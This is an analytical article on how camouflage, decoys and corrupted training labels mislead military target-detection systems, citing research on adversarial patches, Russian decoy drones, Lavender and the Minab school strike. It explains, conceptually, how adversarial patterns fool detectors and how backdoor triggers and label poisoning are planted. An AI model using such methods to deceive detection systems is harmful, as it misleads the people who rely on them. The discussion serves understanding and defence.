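Ordinary camouflage is meant to fool people, and it fools a detector to the extent that the detector uses the same cues. To make an adversarial pattern, a program searches the patterns that somebody could print or paint for the one that most lowers the detector's score. Those patterns would be the set S in the formula for worst-case error. If the attacker has the model, the program can use the model's gradient to guide the search. Otherwise, it can try patterns and compare the scores. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) notes that many real detectors reveal only scores, and reports strong effects on detectors of several designs even under that restriction.

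Such a search can find cues that a person would never notice. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, isolates the effect of arrangement by comparing splinter patterns with the same colours and general look. Some had patches of colour placed at random, and in others a program had arranged the patches to fool a person detector. The researchers dressed computer-generated people in both. In the most affected colour scheme, the detector's average precision was 70 with the random arrangement and 26 with the computed one. The computed patterns also worked against other versions of YOLO, the family of fast detectors that includes the target detector.

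When the researchers repainted a computed pattern in a different colour scheme, it did no better than a random one. The whole test was also digital. On ordinary photographs, they pasted the computed pattern over a person as a patch instead of fitting it to the clothes, and it beat a random pattern by only about two to six points.

An army would prefer a pattern that fools people too. With funding from the US Army Research Laboratory, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, trained an image generator to make a vehicle look like its surroundings while lowering a detector's score. On aerial photographs from New Zealand, one detector's average precision fell from 98.3 to 18.3. This version of average precision requires an overlap of only 0.50, so it is more lenient than the one in the TNO experiment. The accuracy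 of multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text, in recognising whether a vehicle was present fell from 96.3% to about 11%, although the camouflage was not designed to fool them. People in a survey found that it matched the surroundings better than the results of two earlier methods, but the survey did not test whether people overlooked the vehicles.

These figures overstate how well camouflage works in practice, because the generator made a new appearance for every vehicle in every picture. Real paint has to work from all angles and heights. Shrestha and colleagues measured the difference with a model that marks which pixels of a picture belong to a vehicle. When a pattern was fitted to a single picture, the model lost 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area that the pattern covered, compared with 6.5% when one pattern had to serve many vehicles and views.

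### From the screen to the street

A printed pattern stays the same while the distance, viewing angle and surrounding scene change, as *AdvScene* (2026) points out. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a printed pattern reduced a detector's average precision to 60% at close range, but precision recovered to 85% at nine metres. Brighter light also weakened the pattern's effect. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports the same sensitivity to light and pose, and that patterns transfer to other detectors even less well in the physical world than on a screen.

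Some printed patterns do work. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a surveillance system completely failed to detect volunteers who wore them. But a camera usually captures far more detail of a nearby pedestrian than a drone does of a car roof.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tried to hide a car from a detector overhead, using either a patterned sheet on the roof or patterned strips on the ground around the car. When they inserted the patterns into pictures digitally, the strips reduced the detector's score for the car by 85.5% and the roof sheet by 72.6%. Outdoors, seen from about 40 metres up, the roof sheet worked better. It reduced the score by 66% to 80%, while the strips reduced it by 57% in one setting and 25% in another.

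Woo and Lee attribute the reversal to alignment. Strips work by changing the car's surroundings, so they must be in the right place relative to the car, and small errors of placement or viewpoint spoil the effect. A sheet on the roof moves with the car and stays in view. The roof sheet was still unreliable. One car kept 75% of its score when viewed from a drone about 60 metres above a car park.

The reversal also depends on the measure. By mAP, the roof sheet was slightly more effective even on the screen, where it cut the detector's score from 56.2 to 6.0, while the strips cut it to 7.5. A roof sheet with a random pattern already cut the score to 20.0, so most of the drop came from simply covering the roof. The outdoor results may be older than they appear, since Woo and Lee's table of them cites a 2022 paper by Andrew Du and colleagues.

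Shrestha and colleagues tested how limiting a pattern to colours that a real printer can produce changes its effect. To identify those colours, they printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones. They then optimised patterns with and without this limit and compared each with an ordinary decal of the same size. No pattern made any of four detectors lose more than 2.6% more of the simulated vehicles it had previously found than the ordinary decal did.

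Printable colours made the patterns less effective against two of the four detectors but more effective against three of six pixel-marking models. Shrestha and colleagues tried eleven more sets of colours but could not explain the mixed results. The camera's height mattered much more. Against one pixel-marking model, the printable pattern succeeded on 69% of vehicles from 19 to 30 metres up and on 4% from 50 to 63 metres, where the camera no longer resolves fine detail.

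For a physical test, Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without the decal, from distances that matched the simulated heights. The detector found the vehicle in both pictures of all 21 pairs that fell within the range of heights. If the decals' true rate of hiding a vehicle were p, the chance of their failing in 21 independent attempts would be (1 − p)²¹. This drops to 5% when p is 13.3%, so they give 13.3% as the upper bound. The test therefore cannot rule out the 12.1% rate that their simulation had predicted. The bound may also be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position once would raise it to about 35%.

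Each of these outdoor findings has limits, and they do not all support the same conclusion. Woo and Lee tested YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, and a current one might be harder to fool, although results from Fang and colleagues suggest that it would not necessarily be, at least on a screen. Scale models can reproduce a vehicle's size in the picture but not its surface finish, the haze between it and a drone, or the drone's movement, so Shrestha and colleagues make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors. Woo and Lee also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, which is close to the best case for the attacker. An army would rarely have the enemy's model, so it would usually have to compute its pattern against a substitute. Nets and branches require no such knowledge, and on present evidence they look like the more dependable way to hide a vehicle.

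### What the analyst sees

In the earlier example, a detector checked 1,000 sites and found 90 of 100 vehicles. Suppose the owner now camouflages the vehicles and the detector finds only 45. Recall falls from 90% to 45%. The table also shows the same detector's results if half the vehicles had left and none were camouflaged.

| | Before | 100 vehicles, camouflaged | 50 vehicles, no camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
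| Vehicles detected | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Vehicles missed | 10 | 55 | 5 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 | about 48 |
| Empty sites without a report | 855 | 855 | about 902 |
| Total reports | 135 | 90 | about 93 |
| Recall | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| Precision | 67% | 50% | about 48% |

A missed vehicle produces no report, just like an empty field, so the 45 new misses only increase the number of sites without a report from 865 to 910. The analyst sees fewer reports, but would also expect 90 reports if half the vehicles had driven away. Sending a patrol to every reported site would not show which had happened, because it would find 45 vehicles in either case. A patrol that visited 100 randomly chosen sites without a report would find about six vehicles if the owner had used camouflage, and probably one or none if half the vehicles had gone.

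## How do decoys make a detector report what is not there?

Decoys lengthen the analyst's list of reports, whereas camouflage shortens it. Suppose the owner of the 100 vehicles leaves them parked as they were and puts dummies on some of the 900 empty sites. The detector still finds 90 of the vehicles, but it now raises many more false alarms.

### What a decoy has to copy

A decoy has to match a real target only in the features that the enemy's sensor measures. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes how drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded Ukrainian voices before a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. A loudspeaker resembles a soldier only in sound, but that can be enough against an enemy who can hear but not see. Ryan and Singer summarise NATO doctrine as requiring that the enemy's sensors be able to confirm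 the false information in the time available.

A radar measures an object's position, movement and echo strength. Since 2024, Russia has sent cheap decoy drones alongside its Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that it now builds itself as the Geran. The main decoys are the Gerbera, made of plywood and foam, and the Parodiya. According to Espreso, both copy the Shahed's triangular wing and its flight pattern. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) reports that both also carry a Luneburg lens, which makes their echo resemble a Shahed's.

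A Luneburg lens is a ball whose refractive index falls from the centre to the surface. Radar waves that enter it focus on the far side, where a metal coating reflects them back towards their source. Engineers express the strength of an echo as an area, the radar cross-section. For an ideal lens of radius r and a radar of wavelength λ, this is 4π³r⁴/λ². At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a lens 20 centimetres across therefore has a cross-section of about 14 square metres, the same as a metal ball more than four metres across, although it would not deceive a camera.

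Russia also attaches false features to real weapons. It has put mock-up air-to-air missiles on Shahed drones to frighten Ukrainian pilots and attract interceptors, according to a Ukrainian defence adviser quoted in Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*. A Shahed with a real missile of that type had appeared in late 2025, so pilots had reason to take the copies seriously.

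### Precision with 300 decoys

Suppose the owner puts decoys on 300 of the 900 empty sites, and the detector reports 80% of them as vehicles. Bayes' rule gives the new precision. It follows from two ways of working out what share of all sites both hold a vehicle and produce a report. One is to multiply the share of sites with a vehicle by the detector's recall. The other is to multiply the share of sites with a report by the precision. Setting the two products equal and dividing by the share of sites with a report gives

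P(vehicle | report) = P(report | vehicle) × P(vehicle) / P(report).

P stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given". A report can come from a vehicle, a decoy or a bare site with neither, so P(report) is the sum of those cases. Without decoys, the precision is

0.90 × 0.10 / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.09 / 0.135 = 67%.

With decoys on 30% of all sites, it is

0.90 × 0.10 / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%.

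| | No decoys | 300 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles reported | 90 | 90 |
| Vehicles missed | 10 | 10 |
| Decoys reported | 0 | 240 |
| Decoys without a report | 0 | 60 |
| False alarms from bare sites | 45 | 30 |
| Bare sites without a report | 855 | 570 |
| Total reports | 135 | 360 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 67% | 25% |

The owner has made convincing false targets more common, while the detector is unchanged. A test on last month's pictures could not show this increase.

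Each decoy produces 0.8 reports on average, compared with 0.05 for the bare site, so n decoys raise the total number of reports to 135 + 0.75n. Sixty decoys lower precision to 50%. A patrol that visits every reported site would make 1.5 visits for each vehicle it finds if there are no decoys, and 4 if there are 300.

An analyst who doesn't know about the decoys may also overestimate the enemy. Using the detector's usual error rates, the analyst would estimate from 360 reports that there are about 365 vehicles, when there are only 100. Patrols to the reported sites would soon reveal the mistake, though they could not have found camouflaged vehicles, which go unreported. But the sites are usually in enemy territory, and pilots who bomb them may never learn what they hit, as happened with decoys in Kosovo.

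### The cost of a higher threshold

An analyst's obvious response to too many false alarms is to raise the threshold, the score a site needs before the detector reports it. The table shows what happens if the analyst raises it by one or two standard deviations, assuming that the scores of vehicles, decoys and bare sites each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation.

| Threshold | Vehicles reported | Decoys reported | Bare sites reported | Precision | Recall |
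|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 240 | 30 | 25% | 90% |
| One higher | 61 | 131 | 2 | 31% | 61% |
| Two higher | 24 | 37 | 0 | 39% | 24% |

The first increase in the threshold makes the detector miss 29 more vehicles and raises precision by six percentage points. Without decoys, the same increase would have raised precision from 67% to 94%, because bare ground rarely scores high. Decoys score high because their builders copied the features that produce high scores. If the decoys' scores were distributed exactly like the vehicles' scores, no threshold could raise precision above 25%, which is the vehicles' share of the 400 sites that hold a vehicle or a decoy.

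A higher detection threshold also helps an owner who hides trucks under camouflage nets, because a net doesn't have to lower a truck's score as much to hide it. An owner with a limited budget can therefore place decoys at some sites to prompt a higher threshold, which makes nets more effective at others.

### Alarms that people stop answering

Decoys can make people miss real targets even if the detector still reports them. Suppose an analyst has enough patrols for 135 visits, which used to cover every report and find 90 vehicles. If decoys raise the number of reports to 360 and precision is 25%, visiting 135 of them at random would find about 34 vehicles.

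People may also stop responding to alarms that they have time to check. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the volunteers responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. The others tended to respond to all or none. If the analyst responded as most volunteers did and couldn't tell true reports from false ones, the number of vehicles acted on would fall from 60 of the 90 reported to about 23. The detector and analyst together would then have a recall of about 23%, even though the detector's own recall would still be 90%.

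A laboratory task is weak evidence of how people behave in a command post, where ignoring a true alarm can be fatal. Evidence from Ukraine is suggestive at best. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) reports that few civilians now respond to air raid alerts for swarms of Shaheds. Decoys may have contributed, but so may years of broken sleep, and most of those alerts correctly warned of armed drones.

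### How many of the drones are decoys

If a defender treats every echo that looks like a Shahed as an armed drone, the defender's precision is the share of those echoes that come from armed drones. Sources commonly put the decoys' share at 40% or 50%. Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, gave 40% in October 2025, in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. Maurin repeats media reports of 50%. Ukranews reports that decoys can make up 50% of one mass launch, and Euronews (2025) wrote of "up to half" in recent attacks.

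The share of decoys in Russian drone attacks on Ukraine varies from one attack to another. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) used official Ukrainian data to separate attack drones from decoys. In each of the last three months of 2025, attack drones made up 58% to 62% of launches and decoys about 40%. On the night of 5–6 December, however, only 300 of 653 drones were attack drones, so decoys made up 54%. In small attacks on selected targets, the decoy share could fall to 20%. With the same equipment, a defender who fired at every drone would therefore have had a precision of 46% on 5–6 December and 80% in an attack with 20% decoys.

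Larger attacks do not always contain a higher share of decoys. On 22–23 December, 400 of 635 drones were attack drones, so 37% were decoys. The air force was probably estimating, since the numbers are round.

The share of decoys seems to have fallen since. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV* (2026) puts Shahed types at about 63% of the 5,059 drones launched in February 2026, with decoys making up most of the rest. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) reports that 4,335 of 6,583 drones in April were attack drones, leaving 34% that were not.

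The Ukrainian news site Центр журналистских расследований reports the General Staff's count of 6,473 Shahed-type drones for October 2026 in *4859 российских Shahed обезвредило украинское ПВО в октябре* (2026). Rushton's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (2026) reports Ihnat's total of more than 8,740 drones for the same month. By these figures, about a quarter of the drones were not Shahed-type, but the two counts may have used different categories.

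### The cost exchange

Even a decoy that the defender destroys can succeed by costing the defender more than the attacker. Maurin prices a Russian decoy below $10,000 and a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukrainian military intelligence, cited in Militarnyi's *Western components found in Russian Gerbera UAV*, calls the Gerbera ten times cheaper than a Shahed. That would be $5,000 to $8,000, based on Kyiv Post's figure of $50,000 to $80,000 for a Shahed. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times what the attacker spent.

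Ukraine's Sting, a drone that intercepts other drones, costs $2,500, so four of them cost as much as a $10,000 decoy. Cheap interceptors also make it less important to recognise decoys. Firing at a drone is worthwhile if the probability that it is armed, multiplied by the average damage an armed drone does if nobody stops it, is greater than the cost of stopping it. If 60% of drones are armed, a $1 million missile is worth firing only when that average damage is above about $1.7 million, but a Sting is worth launching when it is above about $4,200. Almost any building is worth more than that, so the defender can launch a Sting at every drone without knowing which are decoys.

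This calculation assumes that an interceptor is available and hits its target. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that Ukrainian interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May 2026. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine intercepted began to fall. Rushton reports that Russia launched more than 4,000 in October and that some can reach 600 kilometres an hour. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* that shooting one down costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon. If defenders have to use expensive missiles against the jets, wasting one on a decoy will again be costly.

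The decoys' effect is hard to judge. Ukranews says they have been much less effective than Moscow could have counted on. Anokhin counts hits equal to 17% of all launches in December 2025, but only 5% to 9% on the three nights he lists with more than 500 launches. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*, likewise finds that Ukraine intercepted 90.1% of drones in June 2026 but 93% to 96% during the largest waves. If decoys had overwhelmed the defence, interception rates should have been lower during these large attacks. The comparison is rough, because drones in large attacks often fly deep into the country, which gives defenders more time to respond.

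Anokhin argues that large drone attacks matter mainly because they exhaust air defences and help the more expensive missiles get through. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 44% on 15 June to zero on 6 July, which Welsch takes as a sign of a critical shortage of interceptor missiles. But slow deliveries or heavier missile fire could also cause a shortage, so it doesn't show that decoys used up the stock.

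### Deceived people and deceived models

A crew may fire a missile at a Gerbera decoy because a model classified it as a Shahed, because its echo met a fixed rule about strength, or because they misread the radar screen themselves. They may also recognise the decoy and fire because they think it might be armed. Only the first case would be a failure of machine learning, and counts of interceptions don't separate it from the others.

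The best-known Ukrainian decoys deceived people. Hudson (2022), in the Washington Post's *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system*, reported that Ukraine had built wooden replicas of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Russian drones filmed the replicas and passed on their positions, and Ukrainian officials said the replicas drew at least ten cruise missiles within a few weeks. Nothing in the account suggests that a learned model chose the targets.

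Maurin's own example also involves deceiving people. In January 2025, he was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and did not know who held a nearby trench, so he radioed for help, pretending to be inside it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures coming out of a bunker with an unarmed third, apparently a prisoner, to search the trench. The Russians had believed the call, and their reaction revealed that they held the position.

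Maurin argues that armies should aim deception at the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, and would gain if armies accepted the proposal. Ryan and Singer similarly write that deception can target the human mind, the machines people rely on, or both. But the American doctrine they summarise treats the enemy's sensors as a way to reach a commander, and not normally as the target.

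Russian trenches have reportedly held mannequins, and Miller (2026) warns in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*, published on 9 November, that AI systems could mistake one for a soldier and waste ammunition on it. This is plausible because, to a camera, a mannequin in uniform looks much like a soldier keeping still. However, Miller gives no count of models that have made this mistake.

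Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, started with arbitrary images, altered them at random and kept the changes that raised a network's confidence that the image showed a chosen object. People could not recognise anything in the resulting images. A network trained on handwritten digits still classified some of them as digits with 99.99% confidence, and a network trained on photographs of a thousand kinds of objects had a median confidence of 88%.

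Those images matched real objects only in the features that the network measured, and a decoy doesn't need to match any others. However, the images existed only on a screen, and the researchers could query the network as often as they liked. A decoy builder usually has to guess which features the enemy's model responds to, and may do best to copy the real target closely. The experiment shows that a model can report a nonexistent target with high confidence, but not how often a mannequin or a foam drone would cause that error in the field.

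### When the decoy is known

Maurin also gives the main argument against relying on decoys, which is that a new decoy may work at first, but a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as a fake. Ukraine has plenty of examples because it recovers the wreckage. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukrainian military intelligence specialists took Parodiyas apart and found the lens.

Retraining could restore most of the lost precision in the example. If the detector learned to report only 10% of the decoys and still found 90 vehicles, it would raise 30 false alarms from decoys and 30 from bare sites, bringing precision back up to 60%. But the detector can learn this only if its sensor records some difference between a decoy and a vehicle. If a Gerbera and a Shahed produce the same radar data, correct labels won't help the detector tell them apart, though a second sensor might.

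Nguyen and colleagues also tested this remedy by retraining the networks with their fooling images as examples of a new class, then evolving new images against them. For the network trained on photographs, the median confidence in the new images fell from 88% to 12%. But the digit network was still 99.99% confident about many of the new images after 15 rounds of retraining.

Builders also change their drones. Kateryna Bondar and Nicole Errera, in a brief for the American think tank CSIS (2026), describe Russia testing changes to the Geran in combat and standardising those that work, in a cycle that takes weeks. Rozouvan (2026), in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*, quotes a Ukrainian industry representative who said in June that it was difficult to tell which jet-powered Geran variant a drone was until someone shot it down. Defenders were still collecting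 data to improve identification.

Recognising a decoy is also useful only while decoys are harmless. Anokhin notes that some carry small munitions, and *Gerbera Drone Was a Decoy* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists found a Gerbera that had apparently carried a smaller attack or reconnaissance drone. Rushton describes Ukrainian military intelligence findings that Russia has since enlarged the design into the Gerbera-2, which has a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres. If a model correctly identifies all 40 Gerberas in a swarm and the defenders therefore let them pass, but one in ten is armed, four warheads get through.

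## What happens when the right answers are unknown or false from the start?

Ukraine can train a model to recognise Russian decoys because specialists have taken some apart and know what they were. Developers often lack such certainty. They may have very few examples with a known answer, or have to record an opinion because nobody can observe the answer. Even before the model makes its first prediction, a label that was true when an analyst wrote it may have become false, or an adversary may have tampered with it.

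### Too few labels

A developer with few military pictures can start from a detector that somebody else trained on civilian ones. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They ran six versions of YOLO and two detectors from another family, DETR, on STORE, a dataset that a European defence project recorded at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. The part they used has 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with labels for 10,683 people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks and self-propelled howitzers. Only the project's members have the dataset, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it.

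The best detector, RT-DETR, had an average precision of only 29.3, even though a predicted box needed an overlap of just 0.50 to count and the detector only had to tell vehicles from people, with tanks and cars in the same class. On the stricter measure, which averages over ten required overlaps, the best score was 58.9 for objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels but only 8.1 for those smaller than 32 by 32.

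Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military pictures is still crucial. However, they never trained a detector on any, and they infer this from low scores that have other possible causes. A tank that fills a few hundred pixels may be hard to recognise after any amount of training. Viewpoint also affects the scores. When they retrained the detectors on drone pictures of Chinese cities, one version of RT-DETR improved from 17.5 to 27.1 on the aerial part of STORE, although the retraining added no tanks. Its score on the part filmed from the ground fell from 26.9 to 18.9. Some apparent errors also arose because the annotators had included the gun barrel in a tank's box and the detector had left it out, which reduced the overlap between the two boxes.

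*Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that military pictures help. The researchers, also at TNO, trained a detector to distinguish 15 military vehicles using either 8 or 24 real pictures of each, then added synthetic pictures. Some came from a conventional simulation, which places a 3D model of the vehicle in a scene. Others came from FLUX, an image generator they had fine-tuned on the same real pictures. In a further version, the generator had to follow outlines taken from the 3D models. The table gives the mAP at an overlap of 0.50.

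| Training pictures | 8 real per vehicle | 24 real per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, simulated and generated | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Real, simulated and generated from outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Adding 16 real pictures of each vehicle, or 240 in all, raised the score by 20.2 points. The best synthetic mix raised it by almost as much, so synthetic pictures can replace many real ones if the developer has 3D models. They did not replace all the real ones, since a detector trained only on simulated pictures scored 26.6.

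Synthetic pictures come with labels because the developer specifies which vehicle to generate. But the labels are accurate only if the pictures are, and a generator given eight photographs of a vehicle may get the parts they don't show wrong. The test pictures were also mostly close-ups, so the experiment doesn't show whether synthetic data would help with the small, distant targets that the detectors missed in STORE.

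Scarce labels also make the test less informative. The smallest class in Fokkinga and colleagues' test set had 21 pictures. If the true error rate were 10%, the rate measured on 21 pictures would typically be off by about 6.5 percentage points, compared with just under one point for 1,000 pictures.

### Labels that stand in for the truth

Someone can, in principle, check whether an object labeled "tank" is a tank by going to look at it. Membership of an armed group is much harder to observe, so a model that predicts it has to learn from somebody's judgment of who belongs.

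+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes such a model, a program called Lavender. According to the officers, it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, and it searched the rest of the population for the same characteristics. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

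Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. The training data for this method contain some people labelled as militants and many more with no label, an unknown number of whom are also militants. The method can work if the labelled people are typical of militants. Suppose an army has identified a random quarter of all militants. Each person's chance of being on the army's list is then a quarter of their chance of being a militant, so a model that correctly ranks people by how likely they are to be listed also ranks them by how likely they are to be militants.

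Israel's list was probably far from random. One officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and most of the people Lavender marked were supposed to be junior operatives. The model would therefore have learned from militants Israel had noticed and then searched for militants Israel had not.

The label "Hamas operative" was also applied loosely. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Officers then found that the program marked police, civil defence workers and relatives of militants, who had similar patterns of communication. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar system and suggests frequent changes of phone and address as signs of a militant, although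 civilians also change both frequently during a war.

The best-known number about Lavender is its 90% accuracy. About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the program had marked and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on the ratings without examining the underlying intelligence.

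This figure estimates precision, in the sense used for the vehicle detector. It does not measure recall, because the sample included only people the program had marked. It also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. One officer said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets, which would normally lower precision.

More importantly, the staff compared the program's output with their own judgment. Suppose they checked 1,000 people the program had flagged, confirmed 900 and were wrong about 100. If all 100 mistakes were among the people they confirmed, only 800 were really affiliated with Hamas, and the program's precision was 80%. If all 100 were among the people they rejected, its precision was 100%. A larger sample would not narrow this range. The staff's mistakes could well have matched the program's, since both relied on Israeli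 intelligence and may have shared its broad definition of an operative. For example, if a militant gave his phone to his brother but intelligence files still listed it as the militant's, the files could mislead both the staff and the program.

Even a perfect score for affiliation with Hamas would not establish that a person is a lawful target. A person can be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. According to the Israeli military's statement, a lawful target must be a member of an armed group or participate directly in hostilities. The officers said that the remaining check on a junior target took about 20 seconds and established only that the person was a man. This check could not catch a civilian man whom the program had marked by mistake.

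One officer defended the program by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point about consistency is reasonable, and it is in line with evidence that formulas often match or beat clinicians. But a formula that consistently applies a false label will produce the same errors throughout the population.

The Israeli military rejects this account. Its statement, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), denies that it uses AI to identify terrorists or predict whether somebody is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and adds that analysts must verify each target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with a talk cited by Human Rights Watch, in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described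 a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists". But the talk took place before the war, so it can't establish how the army used Lavender during the war. If analysts did examine every target, each strike relied on their judgment, and measuring how often they were right would still require separate evidence, such as captured membership records.

### Labels that were once true

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. American intelligence had recorded the site as a naval facility, which it had been years earlier.

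The school shares a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its site was once part of their base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which summarises American press coverage. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Central Command, which ran the operation, then used outdated data for the target's coordinates, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

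None of these accounts reports deception. Iran had not disguised the school, and evidence that it was a school had been visible from space for years. The label became false because nobody updated the database after the site changed.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Decoder adds that Maven incorporated Anthropic's Claude model and suggested about 1,000 targets that day. According to CCTV, Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old pictures and excessive reliance on AI, and some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. A Palantir spokesperson rejected the blame, saying the company is not responsible for the underlying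 data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

Other reports put more of the blame on people. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* fault the humans involved, and the article notes that reviewers who didn't compare new satellite pictures with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the record. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it. If that is right, software flagged the problem and people overrode it. These explanations can all be partly true. They all involve a false record, and a perfect image detector would not have helped anyone who relied on that record without looking at a new picture.

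The official findings might settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had not yet ordered the usual intelligence review. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the investigation had been nearly finished for months and would remain unpublished until at least 3 November.

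Old records become dangerous even when few sites change each year. Suppose 1% of the sites in a target database change their use each year and nobody updates the entries. After ten years, each entry has a 9.6% chance of being wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰), so a list of 1,000 targets would contain about 96 errors. An analyst who prepared a few targets a week might check each against a recent picture, but checking 1,000 in a day would take far more people. An enemy could also exploit stale entries by quietly moving out of a listed base, which would then serve as a free decoy.

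### Labels that an adversary has corrupted

In data poisoning, an adversary changes the training data so that the trained model makes errors the adversary wants. The crudest method is to change labels, such as marking tanks as trucks. A backdoor attack is more selective: the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some of the training pictures and gives those pictures a false label. The model learns to associate the square with that label. It can still do well on a test, because the test pictures have no square. Once the model is in use, the attacker puts the square on a real tank to make the model give it the false label.

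Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that when an adversary corrupts a share β of the training examples, choosing both the pictures and their labels, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below β/(1 − β) on any but trivial learning problems. This limit is about 11% when 10% of the examples are corrupted, and 25% when 20% are.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training pictures, 100 of them supplied by an attacker. Of the 900 honest pictures, 100 show a tarpaulin with a vehicle under it, correctly labelled "vehicle". The attacker's 100 pictures show similar tarpaulins labelled "empty". The developer would have the same collection if the tarpaulins covered nothing and the attacker had supplied the "vehicle" labels. Whichever label the model learns for tarpaulins, in one of these two situations it would be wrong about all of them, which is 11% of real cases (100 of 900). Collecting ten times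 as many pictures in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the labels would still be evenly split, with 1,000 on each side.

Random labeling mistakes do much less harm than deliberate ones. If careless annotators got one label in ten wrong, about 90 of the 100 tarpaulin pictures would still have the correct label, and the model could learn from the majority. An adversary can concentrate the false labels where they equal the correct ones in number, which leaves the model no majority to learn from.

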